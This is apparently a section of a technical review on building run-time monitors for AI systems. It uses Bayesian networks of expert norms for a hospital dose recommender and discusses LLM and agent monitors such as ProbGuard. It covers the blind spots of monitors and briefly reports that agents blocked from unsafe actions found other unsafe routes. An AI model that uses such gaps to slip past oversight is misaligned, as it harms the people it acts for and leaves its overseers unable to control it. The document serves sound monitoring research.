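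Monitors of this kind cannot check some norms. Dastani and colleagues point out that checking norms about an agent's internal deliberation requires access to its internal state. A rule that the recommender must ignore a patient's income concerns how it reaches its advice, but the monitor observes only the advice. A requirement that loan approvals be equally frequent across districts applies to thousands of decisions together, so no single input-output pair can violate it.

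### Choosing variables that the monitor can observe

The Utrecht framework allows the norm to use input and output variables that differ from the monitored system's, as long as an easy mapping links them. For simplicity, Onnes and colleagues assume that the variables are the same. A hospital can seldom make this assumption, because its laboratory reports kidney function as a number and a real recommender may return a dose in milligrams, while the norm in the dose example has two values for each.

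The cut-offs should lie where the experts' judgement changes. Suppose a laboratory scores kidney function from 0 to 100 and the norm treats everything below 60 as impaired. The monitor then cannot distinguish a patient who scores 59 from one who scores 10, although a specialist would accept a standard dose far more readily for the patient who scores 59. A third value for severely impaired kidneys would separate them but would add two rows to the dose table. Each further yes-or-no variable that directly affects the dose doubles the number of rows.

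Outputs need the same care. If the usual dose is 100 milligrams and "standard" means anything above 75, a recommendation of 1,000 milligrams counts as standard and may pass. A separate value for doses outside the expected range prevents this, but under the 1/r rule it also lowers the cut-off for the other doses.

A context variable helps only if the monitor can observe it when the output arrives. Frailty, for example, may matter a great deal to a specialist but be missing from the patient's record. Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial if it cannot distinguish two different courses of events, and they describe two remedies. The designer can supply more information, for instance by asking nurses to record frailty, or weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every breach of it.

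Replacing frailty with "over 80" makes the norm easy to check but changes whom it covers, since it now includes fit people of 85 and excludes frail people of 60. Unlike a simple rule, a Bayesian network can keep frailty as a hidden variable, and the monitor can infer its probability from age, recent falls and other information in the record.

### When the output is text or a series of actions

A language model might advise a doctor to start a patient on half the usual dose and repeat the blood test in a week. Checking this advice against the dose network requires converting it to "reduced", which leaves out the blood test. Another language model will probably do the conversion, so the readable network will depend on an opaque step. A flag may mean that the advice was bad or that the second model misread it.

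The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) is a language model with a written prompt. It reads each step of another model's reasoning as it appears and returns a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation. Because it doesn't use a list of output values, it preserves detail that a few categories would lose. It also needs no labelled training data. It is meant to catch faulty reasoning rather than breaches of a local protocol, but a hospital could put its protocol in the prompt. The kidney specialist would then have no table entry to correct and could only reword the prompt and see whether the verdicts improved.

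Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, raise a different difficulty because a norm may concern order or duration. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen is harmless in itself, but staying away too long breaks the norm. A monitor that scores each action separately therefore has nothing to flag until the damage is close.

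The ProbGuard monitor uses yes-or-no conditions that experts choose, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The answers at each moment of a run form one combination, and experts define which combinations are unsafe. The software then counts how often each combination follows another in recorded runs. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 0.168. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses this chain to calculate how likely the run is to stay safe, and it intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

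In tests with household agents, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the baseline's task completion. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further. In ProbGuard, unlike in the Utrecht framework, the probabilities describe what the agent tends to do, and the norm lies entirely in the experts' definition of "unsafe".

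Looking ahead in this way may be necessary for agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe behaviour. In one study, enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers warn that this finding rests on a single study.

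No run-time monitor for language-model systems from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a Bayesian network built by experts. Dantas and colleagues find that researchers mostly specify safe behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which events must happen. ProbGuard learns its probabilities from recorded runs. ShieldAgent may be closer to an expert-built network. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses Markov logic networks (sets of weighted logical rules) to judge how relevant each rule is in an uncertain context. Experience with expert-built norms therefore comes from systems with a short list of possible outputs, and it may not carry over to agents.

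### Three meanings of the same number

Suppose two antibiotics work equally well for an infection, but the doctors on a ward prescribe drug A to 95% of patients, mostly out of habit. If a designer asks the doctors how often they choose drug B, they will answer 0.05. If the designer asks how often they should choose it, some will say half the time and others will say it makes no difference. If the designer asks how likely drug B is to be acceptable for such a patient, they might say 0.99.

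A network built on the first answer describes practice, so it will mark a harmless alternative as suspect if few people use it. Building the network from expert judgment instead of data does not by itself make it normative.

It makes sense to specify how often an output *should* occur when the norm concerns proportions. For example, a hospital might want to spread its prescriptions evenly over three antibiotics to slow the growth of resistance. No single prescription can break such a norm, so a monitor would have to track each antibiotic's share of prescriptions over many patients instead of judging one case at a time.

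The 0.30 in the dose table could also stand for unrecorded facts. In three out of ten severely ill patients with impaired kidneys, something that the network omits may make the standard dose the right one. If exactly one dose is right for each patient, the probability that the standard dose is right is also the probability that it is acceptable, so a distribution over outputs is enough. In general, if experts give each possible output a probability of being acceptable, those probabilities add up to the expected number of acceptable outputs, which need not be 1. Diagnosis comes close to having exactly one right output per patient. CHILD assumes that each baby has one of six conditions, so a low probability for a diagnosis means that it is probably wrong. Treatments, however, often have several acceptable alternatives.

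The Utrecht papers do not specify which meaning the probabilities have. In a footnote, Onnes and colleagues write that the normative model is not designed to predict the output, which counts against reading its probabilities as a forecast of practice. Yet they express acceptability as a distribution over outputs. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a higher probability for one permitted output leaves less for the others.

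The 1/r rule flagged nine of the ten near-equal antibiotics for this reason, and the same problem occurs with shorter lists. If a hospital permits four antibiotics and its norm gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the cut-off is 0.25 and the rule flags the last three. Because 1/r is the average probability of the outputs, any difference between their probabilities puts at least one below the cut-off. Experts can therefore permit every option only by giving them all the same probability.

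Habbema's surprise index would pass all four drugs. But if the doctors had reported their habits, it would still flag drug B, at 0.05, with a threshold of 10%, because a better score does not correct answers to the wrong question.

### A separate node for acceptability

The outputs no longer compete for probability if the network has a separate yes-or-no node, Acceptable, whose parents are the output, the inputs and the context. Its table gives P(acceptable | o, i, c) for each combination. These probabilities need not add up to 1 across the outputs, so all four antibiotics can have a probability of 0.98. Onnes and colleagues do not use such a node, but their framework permits one because the norm can contain additional variables.

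The node also gives a principled threshold, by a standard argument from decision theory. Write a for P(acceptable | o, i, c). Let M be the cost of a miss, where an unacceptable output passes, and F the cost of a false alarm, where the monitor flags an acceptable one. The other two results count as zero. Then:

expected cost of flagging = a × F

expected cost of passing = (1 − a) × M

Flagging is cheaper when a × F < (1 − a) × M. Collecting the terms in a gives the rule:

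flag if a < M / (M + F)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. The threshold does not depend on the number of possible outputs.

A justified flag also takes up staff time. Suppose that checking any flag costs v and that an unacceptable output causes harm L if nobody corrects it. The false-alarm cost is v, and the miss cost is L − v, because flagging would have avoided the harm but required a check. The threshold becomes 1 − v/L, or 0.9 if the harm is ten times the cost of a check. If staff correct only a fraction s of the flagged bad outputs, the threshold is 1 − v/(sL). If s is one half, the threshold in this example falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A ward that overlooks half of its justified warnings should therefore receive fewer warnings, though it would be better to find out why it overlooks them.

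Wrong outputs can differ in how much harm they do, so each kind can have its own threshold. A dose too high for damaged kidneys may cause lasting harm, while an unnecessarily low dose may only slow recovery.

The next table covers the four doses that the 1/r rule flags in the dose example. The acceptability figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Patient | Dose | Probability in the dose table | P(acceptable) | 1/r rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
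|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild, normal kidneys | reduced | 0.20 | 0.92 | flag | pass | pass |
| severe, normal kidneys | reduced | 0.05 | 0.30 | flag | flag | flag |
| mild, impaired kidneys | standard | 0.10 | 0.05 | flag | flag | flag |
| severe, impaired kidneys | standard | 0.30 | 0.60 | flag | pass | flag |

A reduced dose for a mildly ill patient with healthy kidneys is uncommon but nearly always harmless, and it now passes at either threshold. For the severely ill patient with impaired kidneys, whether the dose passes depends on how serious a miss would be, which seems right for a doubtful case.

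The hospital has to supply more numbers to do this. The original dose table needs four, one for each row, while Acceptable needs eight, one for each combination of dose, severity and kidney function. A table of this kind for the CHILD experiment would need 1,440 numbers (6 diseases × 40 sets of findings × 6 contexts). Numbers near the top of the scale also have to be more precise. The 1/r rule depends only on whether a dose's probability is above or below 0.5, whereas with a threshold of 0.9, doses at 0.85 and 0.95 get different verdicts.

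Adding the node but keeping the original dose table leads to an unjustified inference when the kidney result is missing. Because the table makes the dose depend on the kidneys, the network treats a standard dose as evidence that they are healthy. That would be a fair inference if a specialist who had seen the result had chosen the dose, but the automated system chose it without the result, so the dose provides no such evidence.

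Suppose a mildly ill patient has had no kidney test, in a hospital where one patient in ten has impaired kidneys. The standard dose has an acceptability of 0.99 if the kidneys are normal and 0.05 if they are impaired. With the dose table left in, a recommendation of the standard dose lowers the probability of impaired kidneys from 0.10 to 0.014. The probability that the dose is acceptable is then 0.977, and the monitor passes it. Without the arrow from Kidney function to Dose, that probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.896, just below the threshold of 0.9, and the monitor flags the dose. With this correct graph, the monitor warns staff about a missing test when it matters. For a severely ill patient, the same calculation gives 0.951, and the dose passes.

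"Acceptable with probability 0.60" can mean that six in ten such patients have some feature, missing from the network, that justifies the dose. A nurse can then check the patient's chart for it. It can also mean that six in ten specialists would accept the dose for any such patient, in which case further checking will not resolve the flag. The designer has to choose one meaning before asking the experts, because the wording of the question determines which probability they give.

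### What a probability of zero does

Giving a strictly prohibited output a probability of 0, as the prohibition seems to require, causes trouble in a distribution over outputs. IOconfl divides the output's probability given the context alone by its probability given both the context and the input. If a dose is forbidden only for mildly ill patients, then for such a patient the second probability is 0 and the first is not, so the score is infinite and the monitor flags the dose at any threshold.

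If the dose is forbidden for everyone with impaired kidneys, both probabilities are 0, and 0 divided by 0 is undefined. Onnes and colleagues exclude outputs with an overall probability of 0 or 1 from their analysis, which is mathematically reasonable but leaves out the clearest kind of prohibition. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, any test of whether an undefined number exceeds a threshold returns false, so a carelessly written monitor could pass the outputs that the hospital bans outright. The reduced form of the dynamic rule avoids the division by comparing P(o | i, c) directly with 1/r.

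A zero also makes the problem with missing results worse. If the dose table gives a standard dose zero probability when the kidneys are impaired, and the monitor observes a standard dose without a kidney result, the network assigns probability 1 to normal kidneys and so rules out a violation. A zero in the table for Acceptable causes none of these problems, provided the arrow from context to output has been removed, because the monitor never conditions on acceptability.

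No later evidence can raise a probability of 0, so the norm should assign 0 only to what is forbidden, not to what is merely rare. ProbGuard makes a similar distinction in the model it learns. It adds a small constant to every transition that is possible in the domain, so that unrecorded transitions still get some probability, and leaves at 0 those that the domain excludes, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision.

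### When a logical rule serves better

Once a table contains only zeros and ones, the designer might as well write a rule. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for SLEEC norms, named after the initials in the title. Ethicists, lawyers, users and engineers begin with a broad principle, such as respect for autonomy, and look for a proxy that the system can detect, such as the user's assent. They then write rules in a small formal language. Each rule names a triggering event and a required response, often with a time limit, and may have "unless" clauses for exceptions.

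Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the person on the floor. If the person does not assent, the rule instead forbids the robot to call for four minutes. (The accompanying text gives the ban as three minutes.) Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. A model checker, a program that searches systematically for situations in which rules fail, finds that the two rules conflict if the alarm sounds just after a person who has fallen refuses help, because the robot is then both required and forbidden to call. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict.

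A second tool checks whether the whole set of rules still allows the robot to do the things it must be able to do. This check shows that the ban on calling for help without a person's assent would prevent the robot from ever calling for someone who is unconscious, who needs help most but cannot assent. The repair limits the ban to responsive people, so the robot must also be able to find out whether someone responds.

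A Bayesian network offers no such check. Any set of properly filled tables defines a valid joint distribution, so the network will run even if the requirements behind it contradict each other. If one protocol requires a reduced dose and another the standard dose, for example, the experts may assign each a probability of 0.5, and nothing in the network will reveal the conflict. Rules also handle deadlines and sequences naturally, and a rule that raises a flag also explains it.

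Still, formal rules are easy to get wrong. When Calinescu and colleagues later describe the robot's safeguard for falls, they leave out the condition about responsiveness, which would bring back the fault they had just repaired. Automatic translation does not yet solve this problem. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks, had the right meaning. Calinescu and colleagues also recall Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they list the question of when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem.

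Rules of this kind also treat the facts as settled. "The user assents" is either true or false, although the robot's speech recognition may have only 70% confidence in its transcription. Somebody has chosen a cut-off for that uncertainty, probably inside the speech software, where the people who wrote the rules won't see it. A Bayesian network can include the 70% in its calculation and weigh it against how serious a mistake would be. It can also mark a dose as doubtful without forbidding it, as the 0.30 in the dose table does. If the specialists won't give an exact number, they can use the qualitative constraints that Onnes and colleagues propose for building networks to say something weaker, for example that impaired kidneys never make a standard dose more acceptable.

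A rule is better for a prohibition if the monitor can observe its conditions and the experts can list its exceptions. A network suits norms that depend on uncertain facts or have exceptions that require judgement. A hospital will usually have both kinds of norm, and its monitor can check the rules first, then use the network to score only the outputs that break none of them.

Explicit rules and Bayesian networks can also work together more closely. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, enforce explicit norms on a group of software agents and use a Bayesian network to decide when to revise norms that appear ineffective. In legal reasoning, van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Stronger Case*, put rules about which events count as a legal fact inside the network. A hospital could do the same with a node for "breaks the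 kidney rule", whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. When the patient's kidney result is available, the node would act as an ordinary rule. When it is missing, a standard dose would have a 0.1 probability of breaking the rule if one patient in ten has impaired kidneys. The robot's deadlines would be harder to include, because the network would need variables for the time since each event.

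## Drawing the graph with experts

Once a hospital has decided which norms belong in the network and what the probabilities mean, its specialists can start drawing the graph. Researchers have studied this step far less than the next one, eliciting the probabilities. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) calls the elicitation of causal structure "relatively under-explored", and no one appears to have published a study in which experts drew a graph of norms for a monitor. The available guidance comes from networks for medicine, intelligence analysis and criminal evidence.

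### Starting small and defining the variables

Nicholson and colleagues favour starting a graph with the variable of most interest, adding the few variables that bear directly on it, and trying out the result before adding more. If the norm has a separate node for acceptability, that node is the natural place to start. A useful first question for a specialist is "What would you need to know before you could say whether this dose is all right?" The answers, such as the severity of the illness and the state of the kidneys, are candidates for the acceptability node's parents.

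Each variable then needs values that two experts would apply in the same way. One doctor may call an illness severe if the patient is in intensive care, while another may go by general impression. A simple test is to have two specialists independently fill in every variable for the same twenty patient records, then compare the results. Any variable on which they differ needs a better definition.

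Vague variable definitions cause trouble when probabilities are added. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases* (December 2025), Hampson and van Leeuwen separately modelled the same Dutch robbery verdict, each drawing the graph first and adding probabilities afterwards. While adding the probabilities, one renamed six of 23 variables and the other 13 of 52, mostly to be more specific. One had called a variable "CCTV" and could no longer say what it meant. The other warned that a modeller can fill part of a table under one reading of a variable and the rest under another, which nobody looking at the finished table would notice.

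Sorting the variables by kind before drawing any arrows also helps. *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* uses four kinds for clinical networks. Context variables, such as age, are facts that the user enters. Latent variables are internal states of the patient that nobody observes directly. Evidence variables, such as test results, usually have no arrows leading out. Decision variables are choices. The output of a monitored system is a decision variable, and the earlier example of the untested patient showed why it should have no arrow from Kidney function in a network with a node for Acceptable.

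### Which way the arrows point

Arrows need not follow causes, but drawing them the other way tends to take more arrows and stranger numbers.

If a modeller reverses both arrows in the original dose network, so that they run from Dose to Severity and to Kidney function, the graph implies that severity gives no information about the kidneys once we know the dose. The dose table contradicts this. Among patients on the standard dose, 67% of those with impaired kidneys are severely ill, compared with 44% of those with normal kidneys. The reversed graph therefore needs a third arrow, between Severity and Kidney function. It also needs probabilities that specialists seldom think about, such as the share of patients on a standard dose who are severely ill.

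Causal direction is a less obvious guide for the node Acceptable. Kidney damage causes an abnormal blood test, but it is a reason for judging a dose unacceptable, not a cause in the same sense. A sensible convention is to draw arrows from causes to effects in the medical part of the graph, and from reasons to the judgement in the part around Acceptable.

### What a missing arrow asserts

Leaving an arrow out of the graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect whatever numbers the probability tables contain, while a drawn arrow only allows for an effect. Experts nevertheless tend to discuss the arrows they have drawn.

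Suppose the specialists draw arrows from Age to Kidney function and from Kidney function to Acceptable, but none from Age to Acceptable. They are then claiming that, for the same dose, severity and kidney function, age makes no difference to whether the dose is acceptable. A modeller can check this by asking, "Two patients have the same illness and the same kidney result, but one is 40 and the other is 85. Would you ever accept a dose for one and refuse it for the other?" If the answer is yes, the graph needs an arrow from Age to Acceptable.

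Age can still matter indirectly when the kidney result is missing. In the earlier example, a standard dose for a mildly ill patient had an acceptability of 0.99 with normal kidneys and 0.05 with impaired ones. If 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones have impaired kidneys, the acceptability of this dose for an untested patient is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.94 if the patient is younger and 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.71 if the patient is older. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor flags only the older patient's dose. That seems right here, but it would surprise specialists who were told that the graph "ignores age".

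Leaving out an arrow can express a norm. A hospital that draws no arrow from Income to Acceptable has declared that income is irrelevant to whether a dose is acceptable. But poorer patients have more kidney disease, so the graph may include an arrow from Income to Kidney function. If it does, the monitor will rate the same dose differently for rich and poor patients whenever the kidney result is missing. The hospital may not want this, and it is easy to overlook in a drawing.

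Variables with a common effect behave in the opposite way. In the original dose network, Severity and Kidney function are independent until someone observes the dose, and then they become dependent. People find this pattern hard to spot, so software that lists the independences is useful. *BayesL* (2025) provides a query language for checking whether two variables are independent given some others, and for setting probability thresholds. A team could save the specialists' answers as queries and run them again after every change to the graph.

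### How the numbers change the graph

Hampson and van Leeuwen had planned to finish their graphs before adding probabilities, but both revised the graphs while filling in the numbers. One of them was filling in the table for whether the defendant's gun was used in the robbery when she realised she needed another node for whether the robber's gun was gold. She also removed an arrow between two eyewitnesses because she could no longer justify it. In total, she added three arrows, removed seven and rerouted three through the new node. The other added eight, removed seven and reversed one.

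Both said they made these changes because of the numbers, not the extra time. Two people's accounts of their own work on one case can't establish that, but their transcripts show them stopping halfway through a table to change the graph. Specialists drawing a norm should probably try rough numbers in a few rows as soon as they have drawn part of the graph.

The same pair later built a joint network with 51 nodes and 67 arrows. Van Leeuwen and Hampson, in *Casing the Joint*, checked it by dividing the probability of each piece of evidence if the defendant was guilty by its probability if he was innocent. For the six gun nodes together, this ratio was 1, so the gun evidence had no effect on the probability of guilt. A witness had described a neck tattoo that the defendant did not have, which should have counted strongly in his favour, but the ratio was 0.96. Although the arrows allowed these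 effects, the probability tables almost entirely cancelled them, which the graph alone would not have shown.

Before they worked together, the two modellers had drawn very different graphs of the same verdict. One had 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and the other had 52 nodes and 57 arrows. Part of the difference came from software, since one modeller used a free version that limited the size of the network, and they also used different methods. Still, a hospital shouldn't expect a protocol to determine its graph.

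### Reusable patterns

Neil, Fenton and Nielsen proposed idioms in 2000 to reduce this freedom. An idiom is a small graph of generic variables with a description of the reasoning it is meant to capture. It contains no probabilities, because those depend on the problem. In the cause-consequence idiom, for example, an arrow runs from an input to an output. A modeller who recognises the pattern doesn't have to work out the arrow's direction again.

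Kyrimi and colleagues published ten idioms for medicine in 2020. As Onnes and colleagues summarise them, arrows run from a risk factor to a condition, and from a condition to its manifestations and complications. In the dose example, these patterns would give an arrow from Diabetes to Kidney function and another from Kidney function to a blood test. The monitor could then estimate kidney function from whether the patient has diabetes when there is no blood test.

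Another medical idiom covers two conditions that share a manifestation. Arrows run from both conditions to the manifestation, and the conditions should compete as explanations for it, a pattern called explaining away. For example, chest pain makes both lung cancer and coronary artery disease more probable. If the doctor then learns that the patient has lung cancer, that explains the pain, so artery disease should become less probable again.

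### The chest-pain example

Onnes and colleagues show that a modeller can copy this idiom's graph exactly and still get the opposite reasoning. They give lung cancer a prior probability of 0.2 and artery disease 0.25, and try two tables for the probability of chest pain, labelled A and B here.

| Lung cancer | Artery disease | P(pain), table A | P(pain), table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
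| yes | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| no | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With table A, the probability of pain together with both diseases is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.04. For pain with lung cancer only it is 0.075, with artery disease only 0.07, and with neither 0.18. These add up to 0.365, the overall probability of chest pain. Given chest pain, the probability of artery disease is therefore (0.04 + 0.07) / 0.365 = 0.30. Once the doctor also knows that the patient has lung cancer, only the first two combinations remain, and the probability of artery disease rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.075) = 0.35.

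With table B, the same calculation gives 0.185 / 0.3575 = 0.52 after chest pain and 0.045 / 0.1575 = 0.29 after the cancer is known. This drop is the explaining away that the idiom's description requires.

A monitor would behave differently with the two tables. Suppose an automated system is given the patient's chest pain but not the cancer, and concludes that the patient has artery disease. The monitor flags any output with a probability below 1/r, which is 0.5 here. With table B, it flags this conclusion only if it has been given the cancer diagnosis, while with table A it flags the conclusion either way.

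### Constraints that preserve the reasoning

Onnes and colleagues propose adding qualitative constraints to each idiom, so that any probability table that satisfies them produces the reasoning the idiom describes. Two of the constraints come from qualitative probabilistic networks, which use signs instead of probability tables.

A variable A has a positive influence on B if A never makes B less probable, whatever the values x of B's other parents:

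P(b | a, x) ≥ P(b | not a, x)

Both chest-pain tables satisfy this condition for both diseases. In table A, for example, artery disease raises the probability of pain from 0.50 to 0.80 in patients with lung cancer and from 0.30 to 0.35 in patients without it. So an expert who confirms only that each disease makes pain more likely could still mean either table.

Explaining away needs a constraint on the two causes together, called a negative product synergy. For causes A and B of an observed effect c, it requires:

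P(c | a, b) × P(c | not a, not b) ≤ P(c | a, not b) × P(c | not a, b)

Table A fails, because 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 is more than 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175. Table B passes, because 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 is less than 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525.

The inequality is easier to discuss with experts as a comparison of ratios. In table A, artery disease multiplies the probability of pain by 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6 in patients with lung cancer, but only by 0.35 / 0.30 = 1.17 in patients without it. Pain is therefore stronger evidence of artery disease when the patient also has cancer. In table B, the factors are 1.2 with cancer and 7 without. A modeller can ask experts in which group artery disease raises the probability of pain by the larger factor, and can use the answer without exact probabilities. The priors don't matter either, as long as the two diseases are independent before anyone observes the pain.

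A table that violates the constraint may still be correct. The two diseases may really reinforce each other, in which case the modeller has picked the wrong idiom. The constraint only shows that the table and the idiom don't match, and an expert has to decide which one to correct.

An influence has a definite sign only if the sign is the same for every value of the other parents. The specialists' rule that impaired kidneys never make a standard dose more acceptable gives a negative influence on Acceptable at that dose only. Dose is also a parent of Acceptable, and impaired kidneys can make a *reduced* dose more acceptable. The arrow as a whole therefore has no definite sign, and the modeller has to state the constraint separately for each dose.

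The definition of product synergy that Onnes and colleagues use also assumes that the effect has only two parents, so a third cause of chest pain would require the more general version. Each value of the effect needs its own check. For a patient *without* pain, table A satisfies the inequality and table B doesn't, which is the reverse of the result for a patient with pain. All of their examples use yes-or-no variables, and they did not try out their formal proposal with experts.

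### Patterns for rules

Rules often call for absolute constraints. Onnes and colleagues use an example from criminal cases, in which either of two weapons could have caused an injury but exactly one did. A single variable with a value for each weapon automatically rules out both having caused it. Separate nodes are more convenient when each weapon has its own evidence, but then the modeller has to encode the exclusion in the probability tables.

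The idiom for encoding that exactly one of several alternatives is true adds a node D for "one of these alternatives is true", with arrows from D to every alternative and from each alternative to all later ones. An alternative has probability 0 if D is false or an earlier alternative is true. If D is true and all the other alternatives are false, the last one has probability 1. With three alternatives, their probability tables have 14 rows in total, and these constraints fix 12 of them. A hospital could use the same pattern for a protocol that requires exactly one of three blood thinners.

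Other rules depend on whether the facts of a case meet a definition. Van Leeuwen and colleagues handle this with a network that has one layer for the events that may have happened, one for the evidence for them, and one for legal facts. Arrows run from events to the legal facts they may establish. In their idiom for murder under Dutch law, the node Murder has intent, premeditation and killing as its parents. Its table gives a probability of 1 if all three are true and 0 otherwise. Complicity requires that someone else committed the murder and that the suspect either helped or provided the means or information.

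The modellers applied the idioms to a real shooting at a barn. A plan to lure the victim there, together with a fight at the barn, counts as premeditation. The same plan counts as providing aid if someone else fired. The key witness first said the suspect had been present and later said he had seen nobody else. With all the other evidence and only the first statement, the network gives murder a probability of 0.88 and complicity 0.12. With only the later statement, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98, and with both statements they are 0.59 and 0.41. The modellers chose the network's input probabilities themselves, as a proof of concept, without asking legal experts.

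A hospital's protocol might define chronic kidney disease as two low test results at least three months apart. A patient whose kidneys are clearly failing may not meet that definition yet. If the graph has separate nodes for the actual state of the kidneys and the protocol's category, a flag can show whether a drug dose looks dangerous or merely breaks the protocol. When the hospital changes the definition, it has to revise only one probability table.

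A table of zeros and ones assumes that everyone agrees on what meets the definition, but van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute borderline cases. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* raises a more basic objection. According to the paper, ordinary Bayesian networks cannot properly represent how evidence that certain acts amount to a crime combines with evidence that links the defendant to those acts, because the networks' variables are fixed statements about particular people. This limitation matters less for a monitor that judges one dose for one patient, but it could affect a norm about who may approve whose prescription.

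### Checking construction methods against simulations

Nobody knows the true probabilities in a criminal case, so it is hard to tell whether a method of drawing graphs works. Researchers in Groningen and Utrecht address this with agent-based models, simulations in which artificial people follow programmed rules. The researchers can run a simulated crime many times, count how often each scenario occurs with each set of evidence, and compare these frequencies with a network's probabilities.

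*Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios* (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2023) found that networks drawn by hand matched the simulation about as well as those produced by an algorithm. Both did well for most combinations of evidence. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of drawing scenarios. All of them did well when the scenarios covered every possibility. When the scenarios left possibilities out, some methods gave probabilities that differed from the simulation, but a method that treats each scenario as a combination of separate events still did well.

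The modellers in these studies had full information about the simulated world, which experts never have about a real one. The result about incomplete lists is still relevant to norms because protocols rarely list every legitimate exception, so a value such as "some other accepted reason" is probably worth adding. Renooij's *Publications* also lists a paper accepted for 2026 that uses a simulation of eyewitness testimony to evaluate the idioms.

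### Drawing the graph as a group

A norm should usually reflect the views of several specialists, but in a meeting the most senior one may draw most of the graph. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is a method and web platform meant to prevent this. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone and anonymously, see each other's answers, and then revise their own. Nicholson and colleagues described BARD in a preprint, and Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) published the journal version.

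BARD has six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, trying the network on specific scenarios and writing a report. At each step, participants must share their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. They work under pseudonyms, give reasons for their choices, and can return to an earlier step at any time. A facilitator combines their work into a group network and settles whatever they can't agree on. The full training takes about four hours.

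The designers dropped the fixed rounds of a classic Delphi exercise because several rounds for each of six steps took too long. They accept that early answers may again influence later ones.

Two trials tested BARD on probability puzzles. In one, 29 people used a single-user version of BARD, while 30 others had general training in reasoning and ordinary office software. The puzzles contained tempting fallacies, and a network of seven yes-or-no variables was enough to solve them. Raters who did not know which group wrote each report scored the BARD reports substantially higher.

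The other trial lasted five weeks and compared groups of up to eight people using BARD with individuals using other tools for probabilistic reasoning. The BARD groups scored significantly higher on all three problems, but Nicholson and colleagues concede that groups may do better than individuals whatever tool they use. Many participants also dropped out. Of the 198 people who started with BARD, 145 finished, compared with 23 of the 44 who worked individually.

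Both trials scored the written reports, not the graphs, and the puzzles had correct answers that participants could work out from the text. There is less evidence on graphs, but Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues in which even a minimal Delphi-style exchange improved the structures that groups drew.

There is no independent answer to check a norm against, and experts sometimes disagree about one without either being mistaken. If two specialists disagree about whether age affects the acceptable dose, they may be relying on different studies, or one may be following the protocol and the other the ward's custom. Anonymous revision could help resolve a disagreement over studies, but not a conflict between protocol and custom. Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation*, propose recording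 experts' reasons for and against each modelling choice in a structured form. Their proposal is based on an actual dispute between two forensic experts. With such a record, the facilitator could at least pass the question to someone with the authority to answer it.

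## Asking experts for probabilities

A finished graph still needs probabilities. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013, first published in 1995) says that supplying them is usually harder than drawing the graph. Nobody appears to have published a study in which experts supplied the probabilities for a monitor's norm. The evidence comes from networks about diseases, where a probability is an estimate of a fact.

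### A thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists

Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) give one of the fullest accounts of asking experts for probabilities in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, first published in 1999. They were building a network to help doctors at the Netherlands Cancer Institute choose treatments for oesophageal cancer. The part that estimates how far a tumour has spread has 40 variables and needed about 1,000 probabilities.

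The hospital treats only about a hundred such patients a year, so its records held too few cases to estimate the probabilities. There was plenty of published research, but it seldom gave the probabilities the network needed. *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2001), a longer report on the same project, cites an article stating that 70% of patients with this cancer smoke, when the network needs the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. The probabilities therefore had to come from two oncologists, who had little experience of expressing their knowledge in numbers.

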